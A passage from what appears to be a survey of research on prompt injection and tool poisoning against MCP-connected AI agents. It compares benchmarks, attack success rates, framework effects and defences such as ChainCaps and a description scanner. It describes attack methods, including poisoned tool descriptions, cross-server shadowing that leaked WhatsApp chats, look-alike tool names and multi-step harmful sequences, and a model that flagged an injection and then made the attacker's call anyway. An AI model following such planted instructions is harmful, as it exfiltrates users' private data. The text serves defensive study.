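| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never caused harm in the first test but always did in the second, so a model that handles one kind of dangerous combination of tool calls well may fail completely on another. Newer models also aren't always safer. GPT-5.5, which was given only the first test, caused harm 48.1% of the time, about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4.

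### When the user builds the sequence

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) has 483 cases, each a sequence of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. Deleting old archive files, for example, is harmless unless an earlier step left the only copy of an important document in one of them. The attacker in these cases is the user, so the attacks aren't prompt injection as defined here.

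Each test began with the earlier calls already in the conversation history. Another model, playing the attacker, then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call. The test therefore measures whether an agent will finish a harmful sequence, but not whether it would have made the earlier calls.

The average attack success rate across eight models was 80.0% after one turn and 91.2% after three. Seven of the models exceeded 90% after three turns, including GPT-4.1 at 93.4%. Magistral-Small reached only 77.8%, partly because it wasn't always capable of carrying out the request. All eight models are now old, and the results for newer ones in the previous table vary much more.

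The sequence itself accounts for only part of this success. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried to reach the same harmful goal with a single request and no history. This worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, so most of the harmful actions didn't need the earlier steps to succeed. The full attack also allowed up to three turns instead of one, which probably explains some of the 22-point difference. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, so all of these rates depend on its accuracy as a judge.

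The researchers tested four prompt changes as defences on GPT-4.1. The most effective was an instruction for the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of every tool call in light of the whole conversation.

| Defence | Attack success after one turn | After two turns | After three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Marking the user's text | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Listing ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
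| Summarising the user's intent | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms and benefits | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |

Telling the agent to weigh harms and benefits lowered the attack success rate by 28.8 percentage points after one turn. After three turns the reduction was only 6.7 points, no better than telling it to summarise the user's intent. A one-turn test would therefore greatly overstate how well the defence works against a persistent user. All the cases were attacks, so the results don't show how much legitimate work the agent would refuse under these instructions.

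### Permissions that shrink as data moves

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for each call, but the last one sends salary data outside the company. The paper introduces a mediator for MCP, also called ChainCaps, that doesn't rely on the model to notice such dangerous sequences.

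ChainCaps attaches to every piece of data a list of the places it may still go, which the researchers call its budget. When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the set of every destination that the tool's rule file allows for its outputs, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that appear on every list. If the salary data may go only to the user's screen, while the web figures may go to the screen or into an email, ChainCaps lets the agent display the summary but not email it. Because each step can only remove destinations, no sequence of tools can give data a permission that its source lacked. The owner can still make an exception with a one-time approval.

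An agent with ChainCaps can keep all three of Willison's capabilities, as long as the private data doesn't reach the route out. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, running each task three times per model. Without ChainCaps, the agents completed all the legitimate tasks.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
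|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

These are very good results, and the checks added only about 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the attacks that still succeeded moved data where ChainCaps couldn't track it, for example by saving a script to run later or passing data between shell commands. ChainCaps also blocked all 14 attacks that the researchers adapted to it, though 14 attempts are too few to rule out that such attacks would succeed almost 20% of the time.

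ChainCaps can block legitimate tasks more often than the table suggests. It can't trace which parts of the prompt influenced a sentence the model wrote, so it applies to that sentence the restrictions on everything the model has read. An agent that has opened the salary file can't then email a colleague about lunch. On a set of difficult legitimate tasks, this caused false alarms in 45% of cases. Clearing the restrictions between tasks reduced that to 20%, which is still a lot for an agent in daily use.

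The protection also depends on the rule files, which state where each source's data may go and what each tool can do. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with files written by experts and 90.9% with files written from a checklist, and every legitimate task finished in both cases. With naive files, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and half of the legitimate tasks failed. These percentages could have come from a test with as few as 11 attacks, so the difference between the expert and checklist files may be a single attack, but the drop to 27.3% is hard to attribute to chance.

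For an owner with 50 tools, writing 50 accurate rule files is far less work than testing 2,450 pairs, and the files also cover longer sequences that nobody has tested. But the owner has to know what each tool really does. Jiang and colleagues assume the files are correct but acknowledge that a malicious server could hide some of what its tools do.

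## Two studies of whether the agent framework matters

A developer who has chosen a model still has to choose a framework to run it in. Two studies tested whether this choice affects security. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Fence*, ran one model in eight agent designs and found that attacks broke the weakest design 76% more often than the strongest. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 18 models in 12 configurations and concluded that all the resistance they observed came from the models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The figures in *Agent-Fence* are also inconsistent with one another.

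### One model in eight agent designs

AgentFence, Puppala and colleagues' evaluation, uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct throughout, so differences between the designs can't come from the model. The tasks are 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The agent proposes a plan, identifies sources, answers the question, cites supporting facts and then answers follow-up questions in the same conversation. The attacker can influence any text the agent is meant to process, including web pages, tool outputs, shared memory and messages from other agents. Attack text arrives gradually over several turns, mixed with ordinary questions, and the agent keeps its memory between turns.

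The 14 attack classes include ordinary prompt injection, "denial of wallet" (running up the owner's costs) and "authorization confusion" (getting the agent to treat someone without authority as if they had it). A run counts as a security break if its record shows any of these:

- a call to a forbidden tool, or one that exceeds the budget
- a forbidden argument, such as a file path outside the permitted folder
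- an action on the instructions of someone without the authority to give them
- a corrupted memory or a changed goal
- a wrong answer that the record traces back to the attacker's text

This is much broader than AgentDojo's definition of success. Saving a hostile instruction to memory counts as a break even if the agent never acts on it. Software labelled the clear cases, and two reviewers judged the ambiguous ones. Their agreement on a sample was good (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

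The mean break rate ranges from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Puppala and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoGPT-like designs having access to more tools, retrying more often and separating planning, memory and tools less strictly. To test part of this explanation, they switched off features in two of the agents. Removing persistent memory reduced breaks from poisoned search material and manipulated plans by up to 35%. This makes sense, because text saved in memory can influence every later turn. But 35% was the largest reduction, and they didn't measure whether removing memory also made the agents worse at long research tasks.

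The settings mattered at least as much as the design. When the researchers loosened one setting at a time, the break rate rose from 0.18 to 0.46 for attacks on delegation, from 0.22 to 0.49 for abuse of code execution and from 0.58 to 0.81 for denial of wallet. Each increase is larger than the 0.22 gap between AutoGPT and LangGraph. The researchers gave all designs the same tools and budgets where they could, but kept differences they considered part of a framework, such as its retry rules. The owner of an AutoGPT agent might therefore reduce its disadvantage by lowering the retry limit, without switching frameworks.

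### Averages that don't fit the class table

Puppala and colleagues also publish a table with a mark for every combination of design and attack class. A tick means the attack caused a break in at least 30% of runs under the standard settings. A dash means a lower rate, or a weakness that appears only with looser settings or an optional component.

Under the labeling rules, a cross means that the attack can't be tested because the agent lacks the necessary part, but in the table's caption it means that the agent largely mitigates the attack. This ambiguity affects each design's mean, which covers only the "applicable" classes. The mean should exclude attacks that can't be tested but include attacks that the agent resists, with a rate close to zero. The last column below shows the means with every cross counted as zero.

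| Design | Mean break rate | Ticks | Crosses | Mean with crosses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0.51 | 7 | 1 | 0.47 |
| CrewAI | 0.48 | 6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| BabyAGI | 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| OpenDevin | 0.42 | 6 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Deep-Researcher | 0.39 | 10 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Open-Researcher | 0.36 | 9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.34 | 3 | 1 | 0.32 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |

AutoGPT would fall just below CrewAI, and LangGraph would still have the lowest rate, so the ambiguity has a fairly small effect on the ranking. However, Deep-Researcher has a cross for objective hijacking, which means replacing the agent's goal. It is hard to see why that can't be tested, since Deep-Researcher has a goal.

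A more serious problem is that the ticks don't fit the averages for the attack classes. Denial of wallet has three ticks and five dashes. Its average over the eight designs must therefore be at least (3 × 0.30) ÷ 8 = 0.11, and below (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.30) ÷ 8 = 0.56. The published average is 0.62. The same calculation for the other classes that the abstract highlights gives:

| Attack class | Ticks | Range the ticks allow | Published average |
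|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 8 | 0.30 to 1.00 | Below 0.20 |
| Denial of wallet | 3 | 0.11 to 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Authorization confusion | 1 | 0.04 to 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Retrieval poisoning | 4 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Planning manipulation | 2 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.44 |

Three of the five averages are impossible if all eight designs count. Leaving out designs that lacked an optional component could in principle explain the two averages that are too high, but not the average for direct prompt injection, which has a tick for every design. BabyAGI's mean of 0.45 is barely possible. It has three ticks and eleven dashes, so attacks would have to work every time in the three ticked classes and almost 30% of the time in the other eleven.

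The version that Puppala and colleagues published in the AAAI Summer Symposium Series in 2026 has the same rates, class table and contradictions. In it, they still promise to release the code and configurations "upon acceptance". The ranking of the designs may be right, since the mistakes could be in the class table and not in the averages. But the size of the gap deserves little weight until outsiders can recalculate it from the recorded runs.

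### Eighteen models in twelve configurations

Shaikh and Montaruli asked the narrower question of whether a framework protects the model from tool poisoning. They compared 11 frameworks with more than 500,000 downloads a month with a plain connection to the model. In each run, the agent had access to two MCP servers. The legitimate server offered three tools for files and two for web requests, and the attacker's server offered tools with poisoned descriptions or other hostile text. The user made one harmless request, and the attack was usually meant to get the agent to send a secret planted in a shared folder to an address that stood in for the attacker's.

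| Configuration | Successful attacks | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 37 | 810 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 123 | 742 | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 189 | 808 | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 189 | 806 | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 172 | 726 | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 195 | 810 | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 192 | 792 | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 190 | 754 | 25.2% |
| Plain connection | 200 | 792 | 25.3% |
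| Agno | 190 | 742 | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 179 | 685 | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 257 | 748 | 34.4% |

The paper reports attack success rates between 23% and 26% for "nine core frameworks", but one of the nine is the plain connection, which uses no framework and so serves as a baseline. Attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time with the plain connection and 24.4% of the time overall with the other eight, so those eight provided almost no protection on average.

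Even the small differences among the nine frameworks are partly due to which models each could run. Agno, CrewAI, DSPy and smolagents couldn't run GPT-5.5, which had a fairly low attack success rate of 12.4%. Leaving out one such model raises a framework's average by about 0.7 points.

The models differed far more, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%) did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%), but Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) did much worse than Mistral Large 2 (21.6%). In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway. So an owner who sees such a warning in an agent's output can't assume the agent refused.

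These rates may make some models look more secure than they are, because the scenarios come from published attack techniques and developers may have trained their newer models on similar examples. Shaikh and Montaruli mention this limitation. A new kind of attack could produce a different ranking.

### Two checks for a successful attack

The study counts an attack as successful if either of two automatic checks finds something. The first looks for the attacker's address, the secret or an attempt to read the planted file in the tool calls the agent sent. The second searches the log of the server at the attacker's address for requests that arrived during the run. If the model wrote a call but the framework never sent it, the study counts the attack as resisted.

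The table divides the study's 2,113 successes by the strongest evidence for each. The last three rows are the 1,371 cases mentioned earlier, in which the only evidence is a tool call.

| Strongest evidence | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% |
| A request arrived without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the attacker's own tools | 1,067 | 50.5% |
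| The agent read the planted file | 290 | 13.7% |
| The agent used a tool that the scenario prohibited | 14 | 0.7% |

The largest group may be more serious than it looks, because in a real attack the attacker would run the tools, which were imitations here, and could keep whatever the agent wrote in the call. Reading the planted file is less serious because nothing has left the user's computer yet. Counting the 290 file reads as resisted would lower the overall attack success rate from 22.9% to 19.8%.

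The measurements seem reliable. The researchers read 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, and ended up agreeing with the automatic checks. When they ran the whole experiment a second time, the overall rate changed by 0.1 points, and no framework's rate changed by more than 1.6.

Neither check shows whether a scenario tests what its name suggests. The "dynamic registration" scenario is one of those that only mention a mechanism without running it. Its attack success rate of 3.8% (8 of 209) measures how often models act on one particular claim, so it isn't evidence that agents are safe when their tool lists change during a session.

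### The three frameworks with unusual rates

In smolagents, the model calls tools by writing Python code, and the tool descriptions appear as documentation for that code. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models have learned to resist attacks in ordinary tool definitions and that this training carries over less well to code. This could explain the 34.4%, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

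AG2's attack success rate was only 4.6%. No request from an AG2 agent reached the attacker's address, and 24 of the 37 successes were only file reads. The models still wrote the attacker's calls, but AG2's executor, the component that runs calls, rarely completed them. Whether this is useful protection depends on whether AG2 completes legitimate web requests in the same set-up. The study didn't test this, because it ran no tasks without poisoning.

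Pydantic AI's rate is 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocks attacks in the 14 scenarios where the attacker's tool copies a legitimate tool's name. Leaving out the 250 blocked attacks raises the rate to 25.0%, as calculated earlier.

This correction is only a rough one, because it removes 14 scenarios from Pydantic AI's rate but leaves them in everyone else's. Suppose that without the name check a share *q* of the 250 attacks had succeeded. Pydantic AI's rate would then be

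(123 + 250*q*) ÷ 742

This equals 25.0% only if *q* is also 25.0%, that is, if the blocked attacks would have worked as often as the others. If *q* were 10%, the rate would be 19.9%, and if *q* were 40%, it would be 30.1%. A fairer comparison would use every framework's results on only the 31 scenarios without duplicate names.

DSPy, Google ADK, LangChain, LlamaIndex and smolagents never received duplicate tool names, because the researchers' own code merged the two servers' tool lists before registration. When names clashed, the code kept the attacker's version, because the software that connects these frameworks to MCP would otherwise fail or drop one of the tools. In ordinary use, a failure or a dropped tool might have stopped some of the attacks, as Pydantic AI's rejection of duplicates did. Four of these five frameworks are among the nine with similar rates, so some of that similarity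 may come from the researchers' code.

Pydantic AI's accidental protection is also easy to lose. Pydantic's code includes a hint for developers to rename the tool or add a prefix when two names clash, and its documentation explains how to prefix all the tools in a set. This is sensible advice when two legitimate servers both offer a `search` tool, but a developer who gives each server a different prefix will also let the attacker's duplicate register.

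### What a description scanner catches

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that all 11 pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, and smolagents can run code in an isolated environment, but neither feature keeps the attacker's text from reaching the model. An attentive Agno user could still refuse a suspicious call.

To find out how much a simple check would help, the researchers built a scanner that examines tool descriptions at registration for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and lengths over 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions from their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

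| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like phrases | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| All checks together | 20 | 9 |

Adding the other two checks to the search for instruction-like phrases caught nothing that the search had missed and produced three more false alarms. With all three checks on, an agent with 50 harmless tools would get about four false alarms. Most would be hard to avoid, since six of the nine flagged descriptions only recommended another tool by name.

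The scanner rejected 44.4% of the scenarios, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent 44.4% of the successful attacks, because it missed some of the most effective kinds. These included attacks that switch to another language, which had a success rate of 66.0%, and the scenario that targets the inputs of a call ("parameter binding"), which had a rate of 51.9%. The researchers also didn't run the agents with the scanner switched on, and an attacker who knew its patterns could rephrase the text. A scanner like this would stop careless attackers, but it is a weak reason to trust an unknown server.

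### Five rejected reports

Before publishing, the researchers sent five reports to four organisations, and the organisations rejected all of them.

| Software | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP development kit | Tools that change after approval | The application should have tool calls reviewed |
| LangChain | Authenticity of the data it passes on | The library should pass on a server's information unchanged |
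| LangChain | Tool inputs that skip validation | The library works as intended |
| AutoGen (Microsoft) | Changes to input definitions | AutoGen treats MCP servers as trusted |
| Haystack (deepset) | Tool poisoning | Users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

Microsoft's answer is about AutoGen, but the experiment tested AG2, a separate project that developed from it, so AG2's low rate is not evidence about AutoGen. The company deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in Haystack's documentation.

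Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no part of the system takes responsibility for tool poisoning. The individual answers are more reasonable than this conclusion suggests. Developers usually expect a library to pass data on unaltered, and a scanner that misses more than half of the scenarios is not an obvious addition. Still, the answers leave the problem to whoever builds or uses the finished application, and many of those people probably assume that the framework does some checking.

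Finished applications don't reliably fill the gap. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested four tool-poisoning attacks on seven applications that support MCP, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. None scanned tool descriptions systematically, and several stopped attacks only because the model refused. Some protection did come from the applications. Continue, a coding assistant, shows a link's real address when the user points at it, which makes a disguised link less dangerous. But the applications ran different models, so the results can't show how much of the difference between applications came from their software.

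### The same model in different frameworks

The abstract of Shaikh and Montaruli's paper attributes all observed resistance to the models. This is too strong, because AG2's executor and Pydantic AI's name check, neither of which is part of a model, both prevented attacks. The narrower claim that no framework deliberately defends against tool poisoning has much better support, from both the code and the rates.

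The researchers also ran a chi-squared test on the nine similar configurations and found no significant difference (χ² = 3.30 with 8 degrees of freedom, *p* = 0.91). This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test treats all the attempts as independent even though every framework faced the same scenarios and mostly the same models. Ignoring this matching makes real differences harder to detect.

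Combining the models can also hide large differences. Llama 4 Maverick's attack success rate varied by 36.5 points across the nine configurations, or about 16 of the 45 scenarios. But because Maverick is one of 18 models, a change that large moves a framework's overall rate by only about 2 points, and an opposite change in another model's rate could cancel it out.

For a typical model, the evidence of a framework effect is much weaker. The median spread across the nine configurations was 10.2 points, and chance could account for most of it, though it can't plausibly explain Maverick's 36.5 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment, 6.5% of the verdicts changed. If such changes affected all models equally, a single model's highest and lowest rates would differ by about eight points even if all nine frameworks were identical.

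DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 had no spread, and attacks on them rarely succeeded. They may have resisted attacks equally well in every configuration, or they may hardly ever have managed to call a tool. Without unpoisoned tasks, we can't tell which. Only two attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in total across all the configurations, so the framework could hardly have mattered for it in this test.

Other experiments suggest that the software around a model can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran one model in seven agent products. The model acted on instructions added to a tool's description in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. They suggest that the products' own prompts and ways of organising the work may explain the difference.

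An earlier comparison is harder to interpret. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025), agents built with AutoGen rejected 52.3% of 65 attack prompts, more than agents built with the other framework tested. But the study counted an attack as rejected if the agent failed to make progress towards the attacker's goal, so a less capable agent could look safer. With only 65 prompts, the 52.3% figure also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

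### Why the two studies differ

The headline results differ partly because they measure different things. AgentFence's 22-point gap is the spread for one model across eight designs. The comparable figure in Shaikh and Montaruli is the spread within a single model, which had a median of 10.2 points and a maximum of 36.5, not the gap of less than three points between averages over many models. A 22-point gap for Qwen2.5-32B would therefore not be surprising in either study.

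The two studies also count different failures. AgentFence's highest break rate is for denial of wallet, which depends heavily on how often the agent retries. Shaikh and Montaruli looked mainly for attempts to steal a secret and didn't measure costs. A framework that allows many retries could therefore do badly in AgentFence but no worse than the others in the tool-poisoning test.

The length of the interaction also matters. AgentFence's agents had long conversations and kept their memories, so a hostile instruction could take effect several turns after it arrived. In the tool-poisoning test, the user made only one request. Frameworks that handle memory very differently may behave almost identically in such a short interaction.

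The word "framework" also covers different amounts of software. Shaikh and Montaruli gave all the models the same system prompt and tool definitions, and used the frameworks mainly to connect models to tools. AgentFence included whole agent designs, with their own ways of planning, delegating and retrying. The products that Kan and colleagues tested also come with their own prompts. A study that makes prompts and tasks as similar as possible will find smaller differences between frameworks than one that tests each design as people normally use it.

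CrewAI and LlamaIndex appear in both studies. In AgentFence, CrewAI's break rate was 14 points higher than LlamaIndex's (0.48 versus 0.34). In the tool-poisoning test, its attack success rate was only 2 points higher (26.1% versus 24.1%), and 80 of CrewAI's runs ended in errors. Depending on how those errors are counted, CrewAI's rate could be anywhere from 23.4% to 33.9%, so it is unclear which framework had the higher rate in that test.

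For a developer worried about poisoned tool descriptions, the choice of model probably matters more than the choice of framework, since switching models can change the attack success rate by almost 50 points. Switching between most of these frameworks would change little on average, but it could make a large difference for a particular model, as it did for Llama 4 Maverick. A framework's average over 18 models is therefore a poor substitute for testing the combination the developer plans to use.

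## Tools from several servers in one session

A user who installs MCP servers from several developers may unknowingly run a hostile server alongside a legitimate one, the arrangement that Shaikh and Montaruli tested. Because text from every server reaches the same model, testing each server alone would miss attacks in which one server's text changes how the agent uses another server's tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this "cross-server tool shadowing".

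### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server. The attacker's server appeared to offer only a harmless tool that returns a daily fact, but the tool's description contained instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number instead and added the user's earlier chats.

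The agent never had to call the fact tool. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the server only supplied text and the trusted WhatsApp server did the sending.

The user still had to approve the message, but the approval window showed a bare phone number and a harmless opening, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen chats. Refusing every call to the fact tool wouldn't have helped either, because approval controls only whether a tool runs, and this tool's description was already in the prompt, where it could affect calls to other tools. A mediator that allowed messages only to the contact the user had named could have stopped this attack, whichever server's text had misled the model.

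Invariant Labs also got an agent to leak the user's contacts without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that the agent later read. This attack was somewhat harder and required different wording. The two experiments show that such attacks are possible, but they did not measure how often the attacks succeed.

### Tools with the same or similar names

If two servers offer tools with the same name, the host has to track which is which. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that Cursor failed to do this. It added the server's name to each tool's name, but when two tools shared a name, it always ran the one listed first, whichever one the model had chosen. If an attacker's server came before the user's mail server in the list and both offered `send_email`, the attacker would receive the email even if the model had chosen the mail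 server's tool. A test that records only the model's choice would count this as safe.

An attacker can also give a tool a slightly different name from a legitimate one, in the hope that the model picks the wrong tool. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) included such look-alikes among 20 types of attack and tested 13 models on 245 cases built on real MCP servers. The look-alikes succeeded about 50% of the time on average, ranging from 21.7% for Qwen3-235B to 78.3% for GPT-4.1. Attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, succeeded about 33% of the time. Each model faced fewer than 25 cases of either type, so the figures for single models are imprecise.

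Zong and colleagues also added a safety prompt that told the agent to stop if it noticed anything suspicious, such as a request for passwords. This lowered the success rate of credential theft by 21.4 percentage points but raised the success rate of attacks using look-alike names by 9.4 points. The prompt gave no guidance on choosing between two similar names, but it is unclear why it made these attacks more successful.

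### The same attacks with and without MCP

These attacks might depend on MCP itself, or they might work on any agent that combines text from different sources. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to find out which by connecting the same tools to the same models both through MCP and through direct function calls. They used 847 attack scenarios in total and kept the attack texts and prompting the same.

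| Attack | Direct connection | MCP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Hostile request to the host's model | No equivalent | 67.2% | |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The fourth attack uses "sampling", an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. The attack has no direct equivalent outside MCP, so its results can't show how much MCP adds to an existing risk.

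Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP raises attack success by 23% to 41%, depending on the attack. That range doesn't match their results, in which the smallest difference is 16.6 percentage points and the relative increases run from 53% to 211%.

The two overall rates are slightly inconsistent, which suggests that they weight the attacks differently. Any mix of the first three attacks that gives 26.4% for the direct connection would give at least 53.4% for MCP, above the published 52.8%, and including the sampling attacks would raise the MCP rate further.

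The largest difference is the hardest to interpret, because without MCP the tools are ordinary functions and there are no servers for an attack to spread between. The paper doesn't explain what the 19.7% measures. More generally, a model sees only the text that the host puts in its prompt, not the protocol, so it should behave the same way in both set-ups if that text is identical. The prompts or the handling of calls must therefore have differed, but the study doesn't identify how.

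The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current models. The results are a reason to test MCP and direct connections separately, but they aren't good evidence that replacing MCP could halve the risk, especially if the new software still put every provider's text into one prompt.

### The cost of keeping servers apart

Maloyan and Namiot also measured what happens when the host restricts the flow of data between servers.

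| Data flow between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding all data flow between servers stops most attacks but also prevents ordinary work, such as reading a settings file from one server and then querying a database on another. Asking the user can allow such work, but the 31.7% figure is based on the assumption that users read each request carefully. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the attack success rate only to 47.2%.

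The paper proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that authenticates messages and by default asks the user before data moves between servers. Maloyan and Namiot report that it reduces the success rate of attacks between servers to 8.7% while keeping task completion at 87.4%. These two figures probably come from different settings. In the table, 8.7% is the attack success rate when the host forbids all data flow between servers, and only 61.8% of tasks succeed under that rule.

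### Adding more servers

Maloyan and Namiot measured how often attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one server. The success rate was 47.8% when the agent had only that server, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Each additional server gives the attacker more tools to misuse. In ordinary use the risk could grow even faster, because each new server might also be hostile.

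Zong and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They ran GPT-4.1 on 53 financial tasks with two, three and four servers.

| Servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.4% (23 of 53) | 24.5% (13 of 53) |
| 3 | 45.3% (24 of 53) | 28.3% (15 of 53) |
| 4 | 47.2% (25 of 53) | 30.2% (16 of 53) |

One more attack succeeded with each added server, a difference that could easily be chance. In the main experiment, attacks on the same model in the same set of financial tasks succeeded 54.7% of the time, more than in any row of this table. The extra servers also helped the agent complete slightly more tasks, so a user may have good reason to add them.

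The two studies differ on how fast the risk grows, and neither tested a session with dozens of servers, which some users have. A tester should therefore report how many servers were connected and which ones the attacker controlled.

### Testing with real tools

*MCPTox* uses 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each case, the model receives all the tools of one server plus a poisoned tool that represents a malicious server. The attack succeeds only if the model uses a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wants. Calling the poisoned tool counts as a failed attack, so the benchmark focuses on interference between tools.

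The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Attacks meant to change an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of a message, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Those meant to make the agent call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool and 26.7% when it didn't. A changed argument may be harder for the model to detect because the call still looks like what the user requested.

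When attacks failed, the models had usually ignored the hostile text. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. *MCPTox* excludes invalid outputs from the denominator, which makes models that often produce them look more vulnerable than they would be in use. It records the model's proposed call without running it, so it can't detect a host that sends the call to the wrong server.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran real tools and then checked whether files or other parts of the workspace had changed. The benchmark has 12 types of attack and more than 2,000 instances. Attacks on ten models succeeded 40.4% of the time on average.

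The results suggest that a legitimate tool can sometimes protect the user from a hostile one. When the attacker's tool was the only one suited to the task, a false error message from it led the agent to do something harmful 39.2% of the time. When the agent could choose between a legitimate tool and the attacker's copy with a similar name, the rate fell to 14.6%. It rose again to 30.4% when the copy's description advertised it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sets of cases differed. Still, a test that offers the agent only hostile tools probably overstates the risk from such attacks.

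### A combined score for security and usefulness

Zhang and colleagues combine utility and security into one number, which they call net resilient performance:

NRP = utility under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5 has the highest score. It completed 84.3% of the user tasks under attack, and 37.2% of attacks succeeded, so its score is 0.843 × 0.628 = 53.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed slightly more tasks (86.4%), but 60.9% of attacks on it succeeded, so its score is 33.7%.

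The score keeps a model from ranking first just by doing nothing, but very different agents can get similar scores. Llama 3.1 8B scores 27.4%, with 34.1% utility and a 19.7% attack success rate. Qwen3 8B scores 27.0%, with 51.2% utility and a 47.2% attack success rate. That difference would probably matter a lot to someone whose agent handles payments.

The score also doesn't measure how often the agent completes the task safely. It would equal that share only if completing the task and resisting the attack were independent. If both of GPT-5's rates come from the same cases, the true share could be between 47.2% and 62.8%. The corresponding range for DeepSeek-V3.1 is 25.4% to 39.1%, so GPT-5 would still rank higher, but many models with closer scores could change order. Researchers could avoid the problem by counting the cases in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed.

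The benchmark counts a task as "completed" if the agent called the legitimate tools the task required, whether or not its answer was correct.

### Seven applications and four attacks

Benchmarks usually run every model in the same simple host, but people use finished applications. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested the seven applications mentioned earlier. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results for each one.

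| Application | Attacks that succeeded | Partly succeeded | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
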